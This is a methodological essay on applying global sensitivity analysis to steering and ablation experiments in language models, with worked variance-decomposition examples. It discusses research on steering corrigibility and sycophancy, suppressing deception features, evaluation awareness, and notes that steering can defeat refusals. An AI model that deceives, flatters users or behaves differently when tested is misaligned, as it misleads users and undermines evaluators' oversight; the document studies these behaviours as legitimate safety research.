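# Sensitivity analysis of steering and ablation results in language models

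## Steering, ablation and the claims made from them

Steering and ablation are two ways of changing a language model's internal state while it runs. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, use them to find out which internal parts cause a behaviour. People who work on AI safety use the same experiments to argue that some dangerous tendency can be turned on or off, or that changing the right part of a model can make it more honest. Each experiment involves many choices, such as which prompts to use, which layer to change, how strongly to change it, and how to score the reply. Sensitivity analysis, a set of methods from statistics and simulation modelling, measures how far a result depends on such choices. Applying it here requires first knowing what experimenters do to the model, what they measure, and which claims the measurement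 can support.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model common in this literature, has 32. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. The model's activations are the numbers these parts produce for a given input. They change with the prompt, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training.

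Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the residual stream as a shared channel running through the whole model. The token vectors enter it first, and every attention head and MLP block then takes the stream's current contents as input and adds its output to them. Because the contributions add up, a change made at layer 10 can affect everything after it. The last vector in the stream determines a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

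An intervention is a deliberate change to these activations during a run.

### Steering vectors

One popular recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). It starts from multiple-choice questions. One of them asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang; answer A accepts, answer B refuses. The experimenters run the model on the question twice, once with each letter appended, and record the residual stream at the letter. The two inputs differ in a single token, so subtracting one recording from the other cancels most of what they share. The average of these differences over hundreds of questions is the steering vector:

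$$v_L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \big[a_L(p,c^+) - a_L(p,c^-)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of questions, $p$ is one question, $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the answers with and without the behaviour, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) described an earlier method that used a single pair of prompts, for example one about love and one about hate. Using only one pair leaves more of the accidental differences between the prompts in the vector.

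To steer, the experimenter multiplies the vector by a coefficient $\alpha$ and adds it to the residual stream $h$ at layer $L$ and token position $t$:

$$h_{L,t} \leftarrow h_{L,t} + \alpha\, v_L$$

A positive coefficient should make the behaviour more likely and a negative one less likely. At layer 13 of Llama 2 13B Chat, a coefficient of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer (the one that accepts correction) from 0.57 to 0.83, and a coefficient of −1 lowered it to 0.45. The average probability of the sycophantic answer (the one that agrees with users to please them) fell from 0.63 to 0.56 with the negative coefficient, but it also fell slightly, to 0.60, with the positive one.

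The formula doesn't specify the token positions, the layers or the scale of the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the prompt, while Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, add it only at the last position. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) treats the extraction and injection positions as separate settings. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steer five neighbouring layers at once. They also rescale every vector so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average activation with it. Without rescaling of this kind, a coefficient of 2 may change the activations by very different amounts in different papers.

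### Features from sparse autoencoders

For a steering vector, somebody has to choose the behaviour in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from activations without any labels. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million directions. Each autoencoder approximates an activation $x$ as

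$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises activity, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a token. People then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The label is an interpretation, and Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of features for lying or deception, since a model can represent lies without telling any.

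Clamping a feature means fixing $f_i$ at a chosen value $c$ and leaving everything else unchanged, including the part of $x$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. This adds $(c - f_i(x))\,d_i$ to the residual stream, so clamping is steering with a coefficient that varies from token to token. Setting $c = 0$ ablates the feature. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) clamps refusal-linked features at high values to make a model decline more unsafe requests.

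Templeton and colleagues state $c$ in multiples of the highest activation they saw in the autoencoder's training data, and typically tried values from −10 to 10. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 led Claude to identify itself as the bridge. At ±100 the output typically degenerated into nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Some effects depended on small details of the prompt. With a feature for code errors clamped to −5, the model predicted the output a buggy program would have given without its bug. Adding one more input marker to the end of the prompt led the model to rewrite the program correctly instead.

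### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes the contribution of part of a model to see what stops working. Later layers still take input from that part, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement for its output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the part's average output over a reference dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on some other input.

The choice of replacement value affects the result of an ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later components outside their usual range, so performance drops for reasons that have little to do with the task. In that paper's experiments, preserving performance under zero ablation required keeping more of the model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches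 for the constant that reduces performance least. By construction, a component never looks less important under zero or mean ablation than under optimal ablation. Some findings hold across methods. Li and Subramani zero-ablated circuits, small sets of components said to carry out a task, and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the work with mean ablation.

Activation patching is a more controlled relative of ablation. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

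1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.

If "Paris" comes back in the third run, that component matters for the answer. One can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one and see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first direction denoising and the second noising, and argue that they can identify different components. Suppose a third component produces the answer only when components A and B both supply the right information. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, and the same is true of restoring B alone, so denoising misses both. Corrupting either one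 destroys the answer, so noising finds both. If either A or B alone were enough, denoising would find both and noising would miss them, because the uncorrupted component would still supply the information.

The choice of second prompt also determines which parts of the model patching can find. Swapping the landmark locates parts that deal with the landmark, but misses those that handle English grammar or the fact that the answer is a city. Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that a patching result does not show how the model behaves on other prompts.

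### What the experiments measure

The logit difference is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that does not. It is continuous and nearly linear in the residual stream, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when metrics disagree. Probabilities are harder to compare because the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, an intervention that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit, which increases the logit difference and looks like an improvement. Tan and colleagues measure the logit difference at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a line. The slope, which they call steerability, is the change in logit difference per unit of coefficient.

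When the model writes freely, there are no two answers to compare, so some studies report a behaviour rate, the share of replies that show the behaviour. Others report a judge score, for which a second language model rates each reply, usually from 1 to 10. Text quality needs its own measurement. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries towards toxicity. In Llama 8B, they saw an effect only at coefficients of 2 and above, where the quality of the writing also deteriorated. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports that steering against traits such as "evil" after training made models less capable.

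Two measures of a steering effect can contradict each other. Bajwa and Poesio used a yes/no readout, in which the model itself classifies a steered transcript as sycophantic or not, and a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores replies written under steering. With a mean-difference vector for sycophancy at coefficient 1, the readout moved the wrong way, to −0.53 on a scale where 1 is the full intended shift, while the judge's score rose from about 1 to 9.71. It is unclear which measure to believe, because the judge also rated those replies barely coherent (2.88 out of 10) and nobody had checked it against human raters.

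### An experiment as a function

All of this fits into one expression:

$$\text{outcome} = f(\text{prompts},\ \text{layer},\ \text{coefficient},\ \text{feature},\ \text{model},\ \text{judge},\ \text{random seed})$$

Each item in the brackets is a factor, something the experimenter could reasonably have set differently. Other factors, such as token position, can be added, and in an ablation study the replacement value takes the place of the coefficient. A configuration is one complete setting of all the factors. Ten prompt wordings, 32 layers, seven coefficients, five features, three judges and five seeds give 168,000 configurations for a single model.

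Published results cover very little of such a space. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer, but only with coefficients of −1 and 1, and then concentrated on layer 13. They compared the layers on the held-out test questions, so picking the best one probably overstates the method's effect somewhat, although adjacent layers also did well. Tan and colleagues picked their layer on separate validation questions, which removes that bias, but their results still describe the best layer rather than a typical one. Bajwa and Poesio's design is wide for the field, with 147 combinations of three vectors, seven coefficients and seven test sets, but it has only one model, one judge, one seed and one block of layers per behaviour. Sensitivity indices, which measure how much of the variation in the outcome involves each factor, need a sample spread over many factors at once.

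### Three strengths of claim

A claim like "suppressing this feature lowers deception" can mean at least three things. Let $\delta$ be the smallest effect in the intended direction that anyone would care about.

1. **The effect exists.** In at least one configuration the effect reaches $\delta$.
2. **The effect is typical.** Over a stated range of configurations, the average or median effect reaches $\delta$.
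3. **The effect holds nearly everywhere.** In almost all configurations in the stated range, say 95% of them, the effect reaches $\delta$.

The second and third claims mean nothing until someone states the range, including how much weight each kind of prompt gets. The second claim also does not imply the third. Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs across 40 datasets and found that in several datasets, steering pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way, a sign reversal that an average does not show.

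The first claim is enough for some purposes. For example, a single configuration in which steering defeats a model's refusals proves that the refusals can fail. It is harder to show that suppressing a feature is reliable, because anyone who depends on the suppression will encounter prompts that nobody tested.

The deception sentence resembles a published result. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) studied Qwen3-4B using features from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate an MLP block. Each of their 100 templated prompts contained a secret word and an instruction to keep it hidden, followed by a request for the word. They counted withholding the word as deception. They found 112 features that could flip the answer, took the ten that occurred most often in the prompts, and subtracted five times each feature's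 activation. The model then disclosed the word in every case where it had previously withheld it.

That is good evidence for the first claim. It also supports the second if that claim is limited to this template, model and strength, but Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they tried no other strength or model. Taken literally, their formula sets a feature to minus four times its original value instead of switching it off, and plain ablation might have less effect. Pushing the same features upwards should have produced more deception, but it also made half of the deceptive replies disclose the word. A strong push in either direction may therefore simply disrupt the model's ability to keep a secret. Giving up a password that the model was told to protect is also an odd measure of honesty.

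Results on inducing a behaviour do not show whether an intervention can suppress it. Bajwa and Poesio steered only transcripts that did not already show the behaviour, and they point out that suppression needs a separate test. Safety assessors also need this test if they suppress a model's evaluation awareness (its recognition that it is being tested) and then treat its behaviour as representative.

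A developer who wanted to rely on suppressing deception would need the third claim to hold over a range that includes lies the model tells without instruction. A minimum test would be to draw configurations independently at random from that range. If 59 configurations all show the drop, the developer can be 95% confident that the drop is absent in less than 5% of the range. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 configurations, all showing the drop.

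## How global sensitivity analysis divides up variance

Testing an intervention on randomly drawn configurations shows how often it works. If it fails in some of them, global sensitivity analysis can identify which factors make the difference. It divides the variance of the outcome (its average squared distance from its mean) among the factors and their combinations. The methods require only a function that takes settings and returns a number. They come from simulation modelling, where the function might predict the yield of a chemical reaction or the flow of water through an aquifer.

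Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, contrasts global sensitivity with local sensitivity, the partial derivative of the output at one chosen point. For steering, a local analysis would measure how the effect changes when the coefficient moves slightly away from 1 at layer 13. A global analysis covers every layer and coefficient in a stated range, so all its results depend on which range the analyst chooses and how probable they take each value in it to be.

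### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a team steers a model at one of two layers, with one of three coefficients, and records the change in the rate of the intended behaviour in percentage points. The numbers are invented:

| | Low coefficient | Middle coefficient | High coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Layer B | 10 | 10 | −20 |

All six cells are equally likely. The mean effect is 10 and the variance is 233.3. At layer B, the high coefficient reverses the sign of the effect.

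Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved that such a function splits into a constant, a term for each factor, a term for each pair of factors, and so on up to one term for all of them together:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_k) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \cdots + f_{12\dots k}(x_1,\dots,x_k)$$

The single-factor terms are the main effects, and the rest are interactions. Each term must average to zero over each of its own factors, which makes the split unique.

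In the table, the constant is the mean, 10. Layer A averages 20 and layer B averages 0, so the main effect of the layer is +10 for A and −10 for B. The three coefficients average 10, 15 and 5, so their main effects are 0, +5 and −5. The interaction is what remains in each cell after subtracting the constant and both main effects. It is −10, −5 and +15 for layer A, and the opposite for layer B. For layer B at the high coefficient, adding the four terms gives 10 − 10 − 5 − 15 = −20, the value in the table.

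If the factors vary independently, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the outcome:

$$V(Y) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \cdots + V_{12\dots k}$$

Here the layer contributes 100 to the variance, the coefficient 16.7 and their interaction 116.7. Statisticians call this decomposition analysis of variance, and generalizability theory applies it to test scores. The number of terms grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors give 1,023 terms, 45 of them for pairs (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2022, in the paper for the *sensobol* software package). Most analyses therefore report just two numbers per factor.

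### First-order and total indices

The two numbers are the first-order index $S_i$ and the total index $T_i$:

$$S_i = \frac{V(E[Y\mid X_i])}{V(Y)} \qquad\qquad T_i = \frac{E[V(Y\mid X_{\sim i})]}{V(Y)}$$

$E$ stands for an average, and $X_{\sim i}$ means all factors except factor $i$. To compute the first-order index, we average the outcome over all the other factors at each value of factor $i$, then divide the variance of those averages by the total variance. To compute the total index, we fix every factor except $i$, take the variance that remains, average it over all the ways of fixing the others, and divide by the total variance.

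At the low coefficient, switching layers doesn't change the outcome, so the remaining variance is 0. At the middle coefficient the outcomes are 20 and 10, with variance 25, and at the high coefficient they are 30 and −20, with variance 625. The average of the three variances is 216.7, or 0.93 of the total variance.

| | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Coefficient | 0.07 | 0.57 |

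The interaction accounts for 0.50 of the variance. Both total indices include it, so they add up to more than 1. Anyone who looked only at the first-order indices would conclude that the coefficient hardly matters, although it determines whether steering at layer B works or backfires.

Jansen (1999), in *Analysis of variance designs for model output*, explains what the numerators of the two indices measure. The numerator of the first-order index is the variance that would disappear, on average, if one learned the true value of the factor. The numerator of the total index is the variance that would remain if one knew everything except that factor. The first-order index therefore helps identify which factor to determine first. A factor can safely be fixed at any value, and so left out of the analysis, only if its total index is zero or close to it.

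Sobol′ made that last point precise. Suppose a study fixes one factor and uses its results to predict the outcome of every configuration. The error, measured as the mean squared error of those predictions divided by the variance of the outcome, is never smaller than the fixed factor's total index. If the study picks the fixed value at random, the error has at least an even chance of being below three times that index. In the example, fixing the coefficient gives errors of 1.00 at the low value, 0.79 at the middle one and 1.64 at the high one. Predicting the mean, 10, for every cell gives an error of 1, so a study that tested both layers only at the high coefficient would predict the whole table less accurately than the mean does.

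The indices don't show the direction or average size of an effect. Adding 25 points to every cell would remove the sign reversal but leave every index unchanged. The indices also depend on the chosen range. Without the high coefficient, the variance falls from 233.3 to 18.75, and the layer, the coefficient and their interaction each account for a third of it. An index is therefore hard to interpret without the range, the mean and the total variance.

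### Varying one factor at a time

The usual alternative is one-at-a-time analysis, which changes each factor in turn while holding the others at a baseline. Suppose the team starts from layer A at the low coefficient, where the effect is 10. Switching to layer B also gives 10, so the layer seems irrelevant. Raising the coefficient at layer A gives 20 and then 30, so stronger steering seems better. Adding these changes predicts an effect of 30 for layer B at the high coefficient. The true effect is −20, which the team misses because one-at-a-time analysis never tests that configuration.

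The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is instead layer A with the high coefficient, switching to layer B lowers the effect by 50 points. Researchers often choose a baseline configuration that already works well, and the factors may behave differently in other configurations.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, offered a geometric proof that the practice is inefficient. Picture the range of each factor as one side of a cube with sides of length 1, and put the baseline at the centre. Moving one factor never takes the experimenter further than half a side from the centre, so every point tested lies within the sphere that just fits inside the cube. With $k$ factors, that sphere has the volume

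$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}}{\Gamma(k/2+1)}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The sphere fills 79% of the square for two factors, 52% of the cube for three, and about 0.25% for ten. Writing in UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli compares leaving the other 99.75% unexplored to "total blindness" about how the model behaves away from its central values. Even 0.25% is generous, because the tested points all lie on the axes and the rest of the sphere is untouched too.

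The geometry is correct, but I would put the weight elsewhere: no affordable sample comes close to filling a ten-dimensional cube.

One-at-a-time analysis goes wrong because of interactions, which the volume of the sphere does not measure. If a function has no interactions, each factor has the same effect from any baseline, and changing one factor at a time recovers those effects exactly, even when they are strongly curved. One-at-a-time runs provide no evidence on whether interactions exist, but one extra run that changes two factors together can provide some. If the team tests layer B at the high coefficient and gets −20 where the separate changes predicted 30, it knows that the factors interact.

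For categorical factors such as prompts, features and judges, one can count configurations instead of measuring volume in a cube. The earlier six-factor example has 168,000 configurations. One-at-a-time analysis tests 57 of them, and no two of those 57 differ in more than two factors. A random sample of the same size combines unusual values of several factors at once.

### Estimating the indices from runs

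With more than a few factors, nobody can fill in the whole table, so the indices have to come from a sample. The direct approach is to fix a factor at $M$ values and average $M$ runs at each. According to the technical note *Implementation Algorithm*, this takes $M^2$ runs for each factor. With $M$ = 1,000 and six factors, that makes six million. The standard method instead reuses the same runs for all factors:

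1. Draw two independent random samples of $N$ configurations, and write each as a table with one row per configuration and one column per factor. Call the tables $P$ and $Q$ (the literature usually calls them A and B).
2. For each factor $i$, copy $P$ and replace column $i$ with the same column from $Q$. Call the result $P^{(i)}$.
3. Run the experiment for every row of every table. With $k$ factors there are $k+2$ tables, so the cost is $N(k+2)$ runs.
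4. Estimate the variance $\hat V$ from the outcomes for $P$ and $Q$, and compute the indices:

$$\hat T_i = \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\left[f(P_v)-f(P^{(i)}_v)\right]^2$$

$$\hat S_i = \frac{1}{N\hat V}\sum_{v=1}^{N} f(Q_v)\left[f(P^{(i)}_v)-f(P_v)\right]$$

The formula for the total index is Jansen's estimator. Row $v$ of $P$ and row $v$ of $P^{(i)}$ differ only in factor $i$. Half the squared difference between two independent draws equals, on average, their variance, so the sum estimates the variance that factor $i$ causes when the other factors are held fixed. Puy and colleagues attribute the first-order formula to Saltelli and co-workers. Row $v$ of $Q$ and row $v$ of $P^{(i)}$ share only factor $i$, so any covariance between their outcomes must come from that factor. Subtracting $f(P_v)$ removes the contribution of the mean.

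In one row from the invented table, $P$ has layer A at the low coefficient (10) and $Q$ has layer B at the high coefficient (−20). Replacing only $P$'s layer with $Q$'s gives layer B at the low coefficient (10), and replacing only its coefficient gives layer A at the high coefficient (30). For the total index, this row contributes ½(10 − 10)² = 0 for the layer and ½(10 − 30)² = 200 for the coefficient, compared with correct averages of 216.7 and 133.3. For the first-order index, it contributes −20 × (10 − 10) = 0 for the layer and −20 × (30 − 10) = −400 for the coefficient, compared with correct averages of 100 and 16.7. Because single rows can be this far off, small samples can produce negative estimates of the first-order index, even though its true value cannot be negative.

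With six factors and $N$ = 1,000, the method takes 8,000 runs, under 5% of the 168,000 configurations. Estimates from a sample of that size can still have wide margins of error, so each index needs a confidence interval. Jansen tested designs with 1,024 rows on a deliberately skewed function of two inputs, one of which had a true first-order share of 0.25. With ordinary random sampling, the standard deviation of the estimated main-effect variance was 41% to 55% of its mean. Scrambled quasi-random sampling, which spreads the points more evenly and then randomises them, reduced this to 28% or 29%.

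A team can reduce the number of runs it needs in several ways. Sobol′ defines the indices for groups of factors as well as single factors, so a team could treat the judge and the judge's instructions as one factor and save $N$ runs, but it would no longer learn which of the two was responsible. He also recommends subtracting a rough estimate of the mean from every outcome, since a large mean makes the estimates less accurate. Jansen describes a "winding stairs" design that replaces one factor after another in a repeating cycle, so that most runs serve in more than one comparison. Adding more sample tables to the basic two seems to be a poor use of runs, since Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, found that the two-table design performed better than designs with more.

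The formulas assume that the same settings always give the same outcome, but language models that sample their replies add random noise to each run. If this noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then $f(P_v)$ and $f(P^{(i)}_v)$ differ even when factor $i$ does nothing. Jansen's formula then adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance it assigns to every factor, so an irrelevant factor appears to matter.

### Morris screening

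When thousands of runs are out of reach, a cheaper method can at least separate the factors that matter from those that do not. Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, kept the simplicity of changing one factor at a time but gave up the fixed baseline. The experimenter picks a random configuration, changes one factor, then changes another from the new position, and continues in random order until every factor has moved once. Each step gives an elementary effect, the change in the outcome divided by the size of the step $\Delta$:

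$$d_i(x) = \frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\Delta,\dots,x_k) - f(x_1,\dots,x_k)}{\Delta}$$

One such path takes $k+1$ runs. The experimenter repeats it from $r$ random starting points, typically between 10 and 50, for a total of $r(k+1)$ runs. With six factors and 20 paths, that is 140 runs.

Morris summarised the elementary effects of each factor by their mean, $\mu$, and their standard deviation, $\sigma$. A large $\sigma$ means that the effect of a step depends on where it starts, because the factor has a nonlinear effect or interacts with others. Positive and negative effects cancel out in the mean, so *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) proposed $\mu^*$, the mean of the absolute values.

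In the invented table, raising the coefficient by one level changes the effect by +10 and +10 at layer A, and by 0 and −30 at layer B. Counting each level as a step of 1, $\mu$ is −2.5, which looks negligible, while $\mu^*$ is 12.5 and $\sigma$ is 16.4. Campolongo and colleagues point out that a low $\mu$ with a high $\mu^*$ indicates a factor whose effect changes sign depending on the other factors. Comparing the two may be the most useful part of the method for someone looking for sign reversals, and it requires no extra model runs.

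Screening ranks factors roughly but does not estimate their shares of the variance. Campolongo and colleagues tested $\mu^*$ with ten paths on a standard test function with nine factors in three groups. When one group contained only unimportant factors, $\mu^*$ separated it clearly from the other two. When each group mixed important and unimportant factors, the true total indices were 0.436, 0.393 and 0.429, and $\mu^*$ ranked the third group last instead of second. This error did little harm because the groups were nearly equal. $\sigma$ alone cannot distinguish a curved effect from an interaction, and confusing them could matter more.

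Noise is a problem here too, because taking absolute values turns random differences into positive numbers. With a step of 1 and normally distributed noise, a factor with no effect has an expected $\mu^*$ of about 1.13 times the noise's standard deviation. Morris designed the method for deterministic simulations. *An Efficient Morris Method-Based Framework for Simulation Factor Screening* adds control over the share of false discoveries, but it also focuses on deterministic experiments.

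*A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study* (Sadeghi and Matwin, 2024) compares several methods on a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Each method ranked the 784 pixels of an image by importance, and the study then tested how well the network could classify digits from the highest-ranked pixels alone. Morris screening gave the best accuracy with the top 84 pixels. The Morris measures and the Sobol total index did best overall, while two other methods were inconsistent. This is mildly encouraging for screening, which needs little computation, but the study tested only one network on one easy task, and images reduced to 84 pixels are unlike anything in the network's training data.

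### Surrogate models

Another way to save runs is to fit a surrogate, a simple statistical model that predicts the outcome from the settings. Panin (2019) describes the procedure in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*. The analyst chooses configurations, runs the experiment on them, fits the surrogate, checks its accuracy and computes the indices from it. Common choices are polynomials and Gaussian processes, which predict the outcome of an untested configuration from its similarity to tested ones. Querying the surrogate takes almost no compute, so nearly all the compute goes to the initial runs. Schonlau and Welch, in *Screening the Input Variables to a Computer Model Via Analysis of Variance*, use the same approach to screen dozens or hundreds of inputs, and plot the estimated effects to show their shape.

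The result now has two sources of error, the misfit of the surrogate and the sampling error in computing indices from it. Panin derived how fast the total error can shrink as the number of runs $n$ grows. Progress is fast for smooth functions of a few inputs without noise. With noise, the bound on the squared error shrinks like

$$n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$$

for the better-behaved polynomial families, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $p$ measures smoothness. With eight inputs and $p$ = 2, the exponent is −1/3, so halving the bound takes eight times as many runs.

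A surrogate is most useful where neighbouring settings give similar results. This is usually true of coefficients and may be true of layers, since Panickssery and colleagues found that layers adjacent to their best one also did well. Features and judges have no natural order. A surrogate can also smooth away the interaction one is looking for. If nobody runs layer B at the high coefficient, a surrogate without an interaction term will wrongly predict a clear positive effect there. Checking predictions against held-out runs catches this error only if those runs include that combination.

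### Factors that depend on each other

Everything so far assumes that the factors vary independently. This assumption fails when some combinations are impossible or when researchers choose one setting based on another. For example, a sparse-autoencoder feature exists only at the layer whose activations the autoencoder was trained on.

Suppose the team tests layer A only at the middle and high coefficients and layer B only at the low and middle ones, with all four configurations equally likely. The outcomes are 20 and 30 for layer A and 10 in both configurations for layer B. Using the same formulas as before, the first-order index is 0.82 for both the layer and the coefficient, and both total indices are 0.18. The first-order indices add up to 1.64, and each factor seems to explain more alone than it does with its interactions included. This happens because layer A and high coefficients tend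 to occur together, so knowing either factor reveals much about the other, and both first-order indices count the same variance.

Shapley effects remove the double counting. They apply a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let $v(u)$ be the share of variance explained by knowing the factors in the set $u$, that is, $V(E[Y\mid X_u])/V(Y)$. Now reveal the factors one by one in some order, and credit each factor with the increase in $v$ when its turn comes. The Shapley effect is the average credit over all possible orders:

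$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{k!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[v(\text{factors before } i,\ \text{and } i) - v(\text{factors before } i)\right]$$

In the four-configuration example, the layer's share of the variance is 0.82 if it is counted first and 0.18 if it is counted second. Its Shapley effect is the average of the two, 0.50, and the coefficient's is also 0.50. Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 1. When factors are independent, the rule divides each interaction equally among the factors involved. For the original six-cell table, this gives the layer 0.43 + 0.25 = 0.68 and the coefficient 0.07 + 0.25 = 0.32.

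The calculation needs $v$ for every subset of factors: 64 subsets for six factors and 1,024 for ten. Analysts usually average over a random selection of orders instead, but they still have to sample some factors conditionally on the values of others, which may be difficult. Shapley effects can also assign variance to a factor that has no causal effect, because they are based on how well the factors predict the outcome. Suppose the outcome depends only on the layer, but every team that steers layer A uses one judge and every team that steers layer B uses another. The judge then receives half of the variance. Researchers designing a new experiment can avoid this by varying the layer and the judge independently, but that is no longer possible for data pooled from published studies.

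### When variance is the wrong measure

Variance summarizes outcomes well when they cluster around a mean. Puy and colleagues warn that it may represent uncertainty poorly when the distribution is highly skewed or has several peaks. Steering can produce such a distribution if it works on most prompts and backfires badly on a few, in which case the mean describes neither group of prompts.

The simplest remedy is to change the outcome variable. An analyst concerned with sign reversals can score each configuration 1 if the effect is negative and 0 otherwise. The table then has a single 1, for layer B at the high coefficient. The first-order indices become 0.20 for the layer and 0.40 for the coefficient, and the total indices become 0.60 and 0.80. The coefficient is now the more important factor, although the layer accounted for more of the variance in effect size. Both rankings are correct because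 they describe different outcomes. The new outcome requires no new runs, but if reversals are rare, the sample may contain too few to give stable estimates.

Distribution-based measures compare whole distributions instead. Sadeghi and Matwin describe one called delta:

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\,E_{X_i}\!\left[\int \left|f_Y(y) - f_{Y\mid X_i}(y)\right|dy\right]$$

Here $f_Y$ is the probability density of the outcome over all configurations, and $f_{Y\mid X_i}$ is its density when factor $i$ has a known value. Delta is 0 if knowing the factor never changes the distribution, and it cannot exceed 1. Any transformation that keeps outcomes in the same order leaves delta unchanged. For example, if the outcome is a steered model's logit difference between two answers, converting it to a probability doesn't change delta but may considerably change the variance-based indices.

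For the six cells, with sums in place of the integral, delta is 0.33 for the layer and 0.50 for the coefficient. This again reverses the variance-based ranking. Delta does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are, so moving probability from 10 to 20 counts as much as moving it from 10 to −20. This is a serious drawback when large failures matter more than small ones. Delta also does not split into main effects and interactions.

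Estimating delta requires estimating densities, which takes more data than estimating averages. Sadeghi and Matwin used a sample setting of 1,000 for delta, compared with 300 for the Sobol indices and 50 for Morris screening. In small samples, two estimated densities differ by chance, so even an irrelevant factor gets a positive delta. Shuffling the factor's values among the runs and recomputing delta many times shows how large delta can be by chance alone.

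## Applying sensitivity analysis to interventions on language models

No one appears to have published a full global sensitivity analysis of the design choices in a steering experiment. The audit described below is therefore a proposal, though each of its parts is an established method.

Two studies come close to a sensitivity analysis of steering or ablation results. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) applies Jansen's formula to single components of a model. Guo, Du and Chen replace a component's output with zeros or with its output on a similar prompt, then divide half the mean squared change in the logit difference by the variance of the logit difference across prompts. When GPT-2 small recalled facts, the index for the first MLP block was 2.31 times as large with the output from a similar prompt as with zeros, so an ablation study should include the replacement method among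 its factors. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses steering along gender and race directions to look for bias. It measures a model's sensitivity to a concept by the slope of the model's output against the steering coefficient, for example how much a loan applicant's predicted credit risk changes as the steering moves from masculine to feminine. But Cyberey, Ji and Evans select the layer and the vector in advance, so the slope doesn't show how much either choice affects the result.

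### Layers and features as factors

It is safer to treat layer number and feature number as categories, because the effect of steering need not change smoothly from layer 12 to layer 13, and feature numbers are only labels. Sobol indices can still be used, since the formulas require only averages over the values of a factor, and one can average over eight layers as easily as over a range of temperatures. A survey, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), therefore goes too far when it calls the indices inappropriate for categorical variables because variance decomposition is "grounded in continuous variables". *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) computes the whole decomposition for categories, and warns that it may not be unique when many combinations are missing from the data.

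Morris screening is harder to apply to categorical factors. A step from one judge to another has no direction, so the signed mean effect of many random steps tends towards zero even if the judges disagree badly. Only the mean absolute effect and the standard deviation are useful for such factors.

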